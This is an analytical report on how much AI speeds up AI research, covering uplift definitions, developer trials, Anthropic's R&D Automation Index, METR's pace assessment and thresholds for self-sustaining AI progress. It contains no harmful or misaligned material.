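All of these models depend on how much AI contributes to research. By autumn 2026, published figures for Anthropic alone ranged from less than a factor of two to a factor of eight, largely because they measured different things.

### Four quantities people call uplift

People use "uplift" for at least four quantities:

- **Speed on a task:** how much sooner someone finishes a given piece of work.
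- **Amount of code:** how much code each engineer produces.
- **Research output:** how much useful research the same staff get done.
- **Rate of AI progress:** how much AI capability improves in a year.

AI can raise the quantities at the top of this list far more than those at the bottom. Suppose an AI agent makes coding ten times as fast, and coding takes up half of a researcher's day. The other half takes as long as before, so the researcher does only 1.8 times as much work. The amount of code may rise by more than that, because people ask AI for programs they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth writing. Those extra programs are usually less valuable, so research output rises less than the amount of code.

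The rate of progress rises least, because research also needs computation for experiments. With labour's weight at 0.23, the middle of Kwa's range, multiplying research labour by 1.8 makes software improve about 15% faster. If software accounts for half of all progress, a tenfold gain in coding speed makes AI capability improve only 7% faster.

Figures from Anthropic follow this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. METR examined Anthropic from August to October and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, METR thinks Anthropic's models are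 improving about twice as fast as before and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

| Quantity at Anthropic | Increase | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 | Company records |
| Research staff's output | 4 times | March 2026 | Staff's own estimates |
| Researchers' productivity | 2.5 times | July 2026 | Kwa's estimate |
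| Pace of AI progress | 2 times, or about 1.7 times from AI alone | October 2026 | METR's judgement, from benchmark scores, internal data and interviews; the AI Futures Project derived the 1.7 from it |

The rows have different dates and baselines, so the ratios between them are only rough. The drop after the first row is partly because people still have to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

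### Trials and surveys of developers

In the best-known controlled experiment on task speed, METR's Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025 to do 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

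The tools in that trial are long out of date, but the developers' mistake still matters because much of the later evidence relies on people's own estimates. METR (2025) was running a longer replication by November 2025 and published results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. They also probably understate the speedup, because some developers kept tasks out of the experiment that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

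That problem gets worse as AI improves. People are least willing to work without AI on the tasks where it helps most, so a trial that relies on volunteers misses the largest gains.

In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Neither the trials nor the survey shows how many more research questions a team can answer with AI.

A trial of how AI affects research would have to give researchers different levels of AI help and compare what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues list a randomised trial of the productivity gains from more capable AI among the data they would like to see.

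### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The company divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated each one every month on a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels:

- **Level 3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
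- **Level 4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.
- **Level 5, fully autonomous:** AI finds the problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement.

By August, Claude led 26% of the work and either led or collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic put none of the work at level 5. According to Globaia, the share that Claude led rose from 1% in March to 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August.

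These ratings are self-reported, and Claude made them from internal records such as Slack messages. Claude's ratings matched those by Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude therefore seems no less consistent than the staff, but all the raters were either Anthropic's employees or its own model.

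The index doesn't directly give a figure for uplift, because it doesn't record how much human time each level saves. The table shows the possible uplift under three sets of invented assumptions. In each, Claude leads 26% of the work and collaborates on 64%, and the remaining 10% takes as long as before.

| Human time still needed when AI leads | Human time still needed when AI collaborates | Resulting uplift in research labour |
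|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 60% | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 40% | 2.6 times |

The share of work that Claude leads also can't stand in for f, the automated share of tasks in Kwa's model. If it did, the rise from 1% to 26% in five months would mean automation was advancing about five times as fast as the quickest pace in his range. The share probably rose so fast partly because staff changed how they used Claude. People can switch within weeks from directing an AI closely to checking its finished work, without a matching improvement in what the AI can do.

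Anthropic's staff surveys have had problems too. METR (2026) reviewed a survey used in the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It covered only 16 people, and METR also criticised its questions and framing. The March poll was larger but still relied on people's estimates of their own gains.

Anthropic has been more cautious about how much AI speeds up progress than about how much work Claude does. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, it reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The AI Futures Project calculates from METR's figures that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by October. This is less than a doubling, so METR's assessment doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's.

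OpenAI's September 2026 report on research acceleration shows how much its researchers spend on coding agents (chart reproduced in Willison 2026). The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

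Both OpenAI figures measure the inputs to research rather than its output. The company seems to find coding agents worth paying for, since $600 a day adds up to about $150,000 over a working year. But a researcher who spends ten times as much on agents may not get ten times as much from them.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's November assessment comes closest of these measurements to the quantity forecasters need. METR used internal data, interviews with staff, and benchmark scores for models Anthropic hadn't released. It fitted a trend to the scores over time on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since then, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

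METR's overall judgement of about twofold is for well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Adding models from other companies lowers the slope ratio to 1.4. That figure is the better guide if Anthropic was behind the leading companies in 2025 and has since been catching up, but it is too low if those companies' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks.

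A slope also doesn't show what caused the change. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 times from AI alone follows from that guess if the causes multiply, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. METR found that the gain came mostly from AI helping researchers, and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

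A single strong model can also change the slope greatly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written after the release of Mythos Preview, estimates Anthropic's speed-up at that point at 1.86 to 4.28 times. Writers at the publication Scheme argue that METR's data fit a one-time jump as well as they fit a loop that keeps getting stronger. If the jump came from one larger training run, they think the real speed-up could be only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

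Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if staff and computation stopped growing. They multiply three numbers and say that it would if the product exceeds 1:

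- **Return to research:** how fast software efficiency grows, divided by how fast research effort grows. They put both at about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1.
- **Effect of software on capability:** how many points AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when software efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They estimate 6.5 points from past scores and training computation.
- **Effect of capability on research:** how much an extra point on the index increases research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

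The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this measure Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

The paper's rough estimate is that uplift actually grew by 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when researchers had no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. The estimate assumes that uplift rose over those 16 points from 1, meaning no speedup, to the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported. Reaching the threshold would have required uplift to rise about twelvefold over the same period.

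The 9% is probably too high, because according to the paper the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. The figure also describes people's productivity, while research effort includes computation too. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, 9% becomes 3%.

But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites estimates of yearly software progress that range from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold, when all kinds of software improvement are counted. At tenfold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. At 2.5-fold, one estimate for the largest training runs, the threshold rises to about 18%. Research effort may also now be growing faster than threefold a year, because companies are using far more computation to run AI researchers. That would lower the return and raise the threshold.

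In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

They conclude that the loop is strengthening because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The gain from the latest models could therefore be higher than the 9% average since early 2025. For example, if uplift had doubled over the last four of the 16 points, the recent gain would be 17% a point, which is above the threshold.

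The paper also suggests estimating the effect of capability on research from spending. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. Multiplying that share by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, the extent to which better AI can substitute for more AI, gives the gain in research effort per point of capability. By hand calculation, a gain of 15% per point would require AI companies to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, and the factor comes from studies published in 2023.

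Even below the threshold, the loop can have a large effect. With constant responses, software progress would eventually be at least 2.3 times as fast as without the loop if each point increased research effort by 9%, and at least 1.2 times as fast if each point increased it by 3%. These are hand calculations of long-run speeds, which would take years to reach.

Fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition and says that progress can be rapid while the loop is weak, and that the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration.

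AI may also stop helping sooner than the recent trend suggests. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that can pick apples only from the lower branches. The agent quickly finds the easy improvements but can't find the harder ones. Forecasters who extrapolate from those early gains would overestimate how much of the later research AI can do.

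Another possibility is that AI speeds up only the parts of research whose results are easy to check. Benchmark scores could then rise quickly while AI remained weak at choosing research directions or at messier work outside research. METR's twofold estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, so it can't rule this out.

### What the models assume for 2026

The models need different quantities, and only some of those have a published measurement.

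| Model | Quantity it needs | Value in the model | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, 2025 rerun | Share of AI research tasks that AI could do | 2.5% in late 2024 | Anthropic's index, which rates how staff work, not what AI could do |
| GATE | How much faster research goes when its budget grows | 10% faster for a doubled budget | No direct measurement at AI companies |
| AI 2027 timelines model | AI's effect on the overall pace of progress | 1.5 or 2.6 times in October 2026 | About 1.7 times, which the AI Futures Project derived from METR's estimates |
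| AI Futures Model | Uplift in coding | 2 times in August 2026, by Kokotajlo's estimate | Staff surveys and transcripts of work with coding agents |
| Kwa's simplified model | Uplift in research labour | 1.33 to 2 times in January 2026 | Staff surveys and Kwa's July estimate of 2.5 |

The two values for the AI 2027 model extend the earlier hand calculation to October 2026. The lower value assumes that task length grows exponentially, and the higher that it grows superexponentially. Both include the bug that gave AI too much influence early on. Using the formula the forecasters intended lowers them to 1.1 and 1.4. The 1.7 derived from METR's estimates is higher than both corrected values, though METR's full range includes 1.4.

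Kwa's uplift inputs look reasonable compared with the surveys, but his model implies a much smaller effect on progress than METR reports. With mid-range inputs, AI multiplies research labour by about 2.2 in October 2026. That makes software improve about 17% faster and effective compute grow about 11% faster.

Under Kwa's equations, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 35 to increase the overall pace 1.7-fold. Even with labour's weight at the top of his range, the multiplier would have to be more than 8. Nobody has reported an uplift that large for Anthropic's researchers.

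The figures are consistent at the low end of METR's range. If Anthropic's overall pace is 1.3 times its earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, the uplift in research labour needed to produce it is between 2.5 and 4.5, close to the estimates from Kwa and from Anthropic's staff. If the pace has doubled, then probably either labour matters more in research than Kwa assumes, or benchmark scores have risen faster than the underlying capability. If labour does matter more, his model would also understate the years that partial automation saves.

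Labour's weight is therefore one of the most useful quantities to measure, but there is little evidence on it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. They also cite a study that tried to measure how easily labour and computation can replace each other in AI research but got inconclusive results.

An AI company could measure how labour and computation affect research progress by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but this would be expensive. The paper suggests cheaper options, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.
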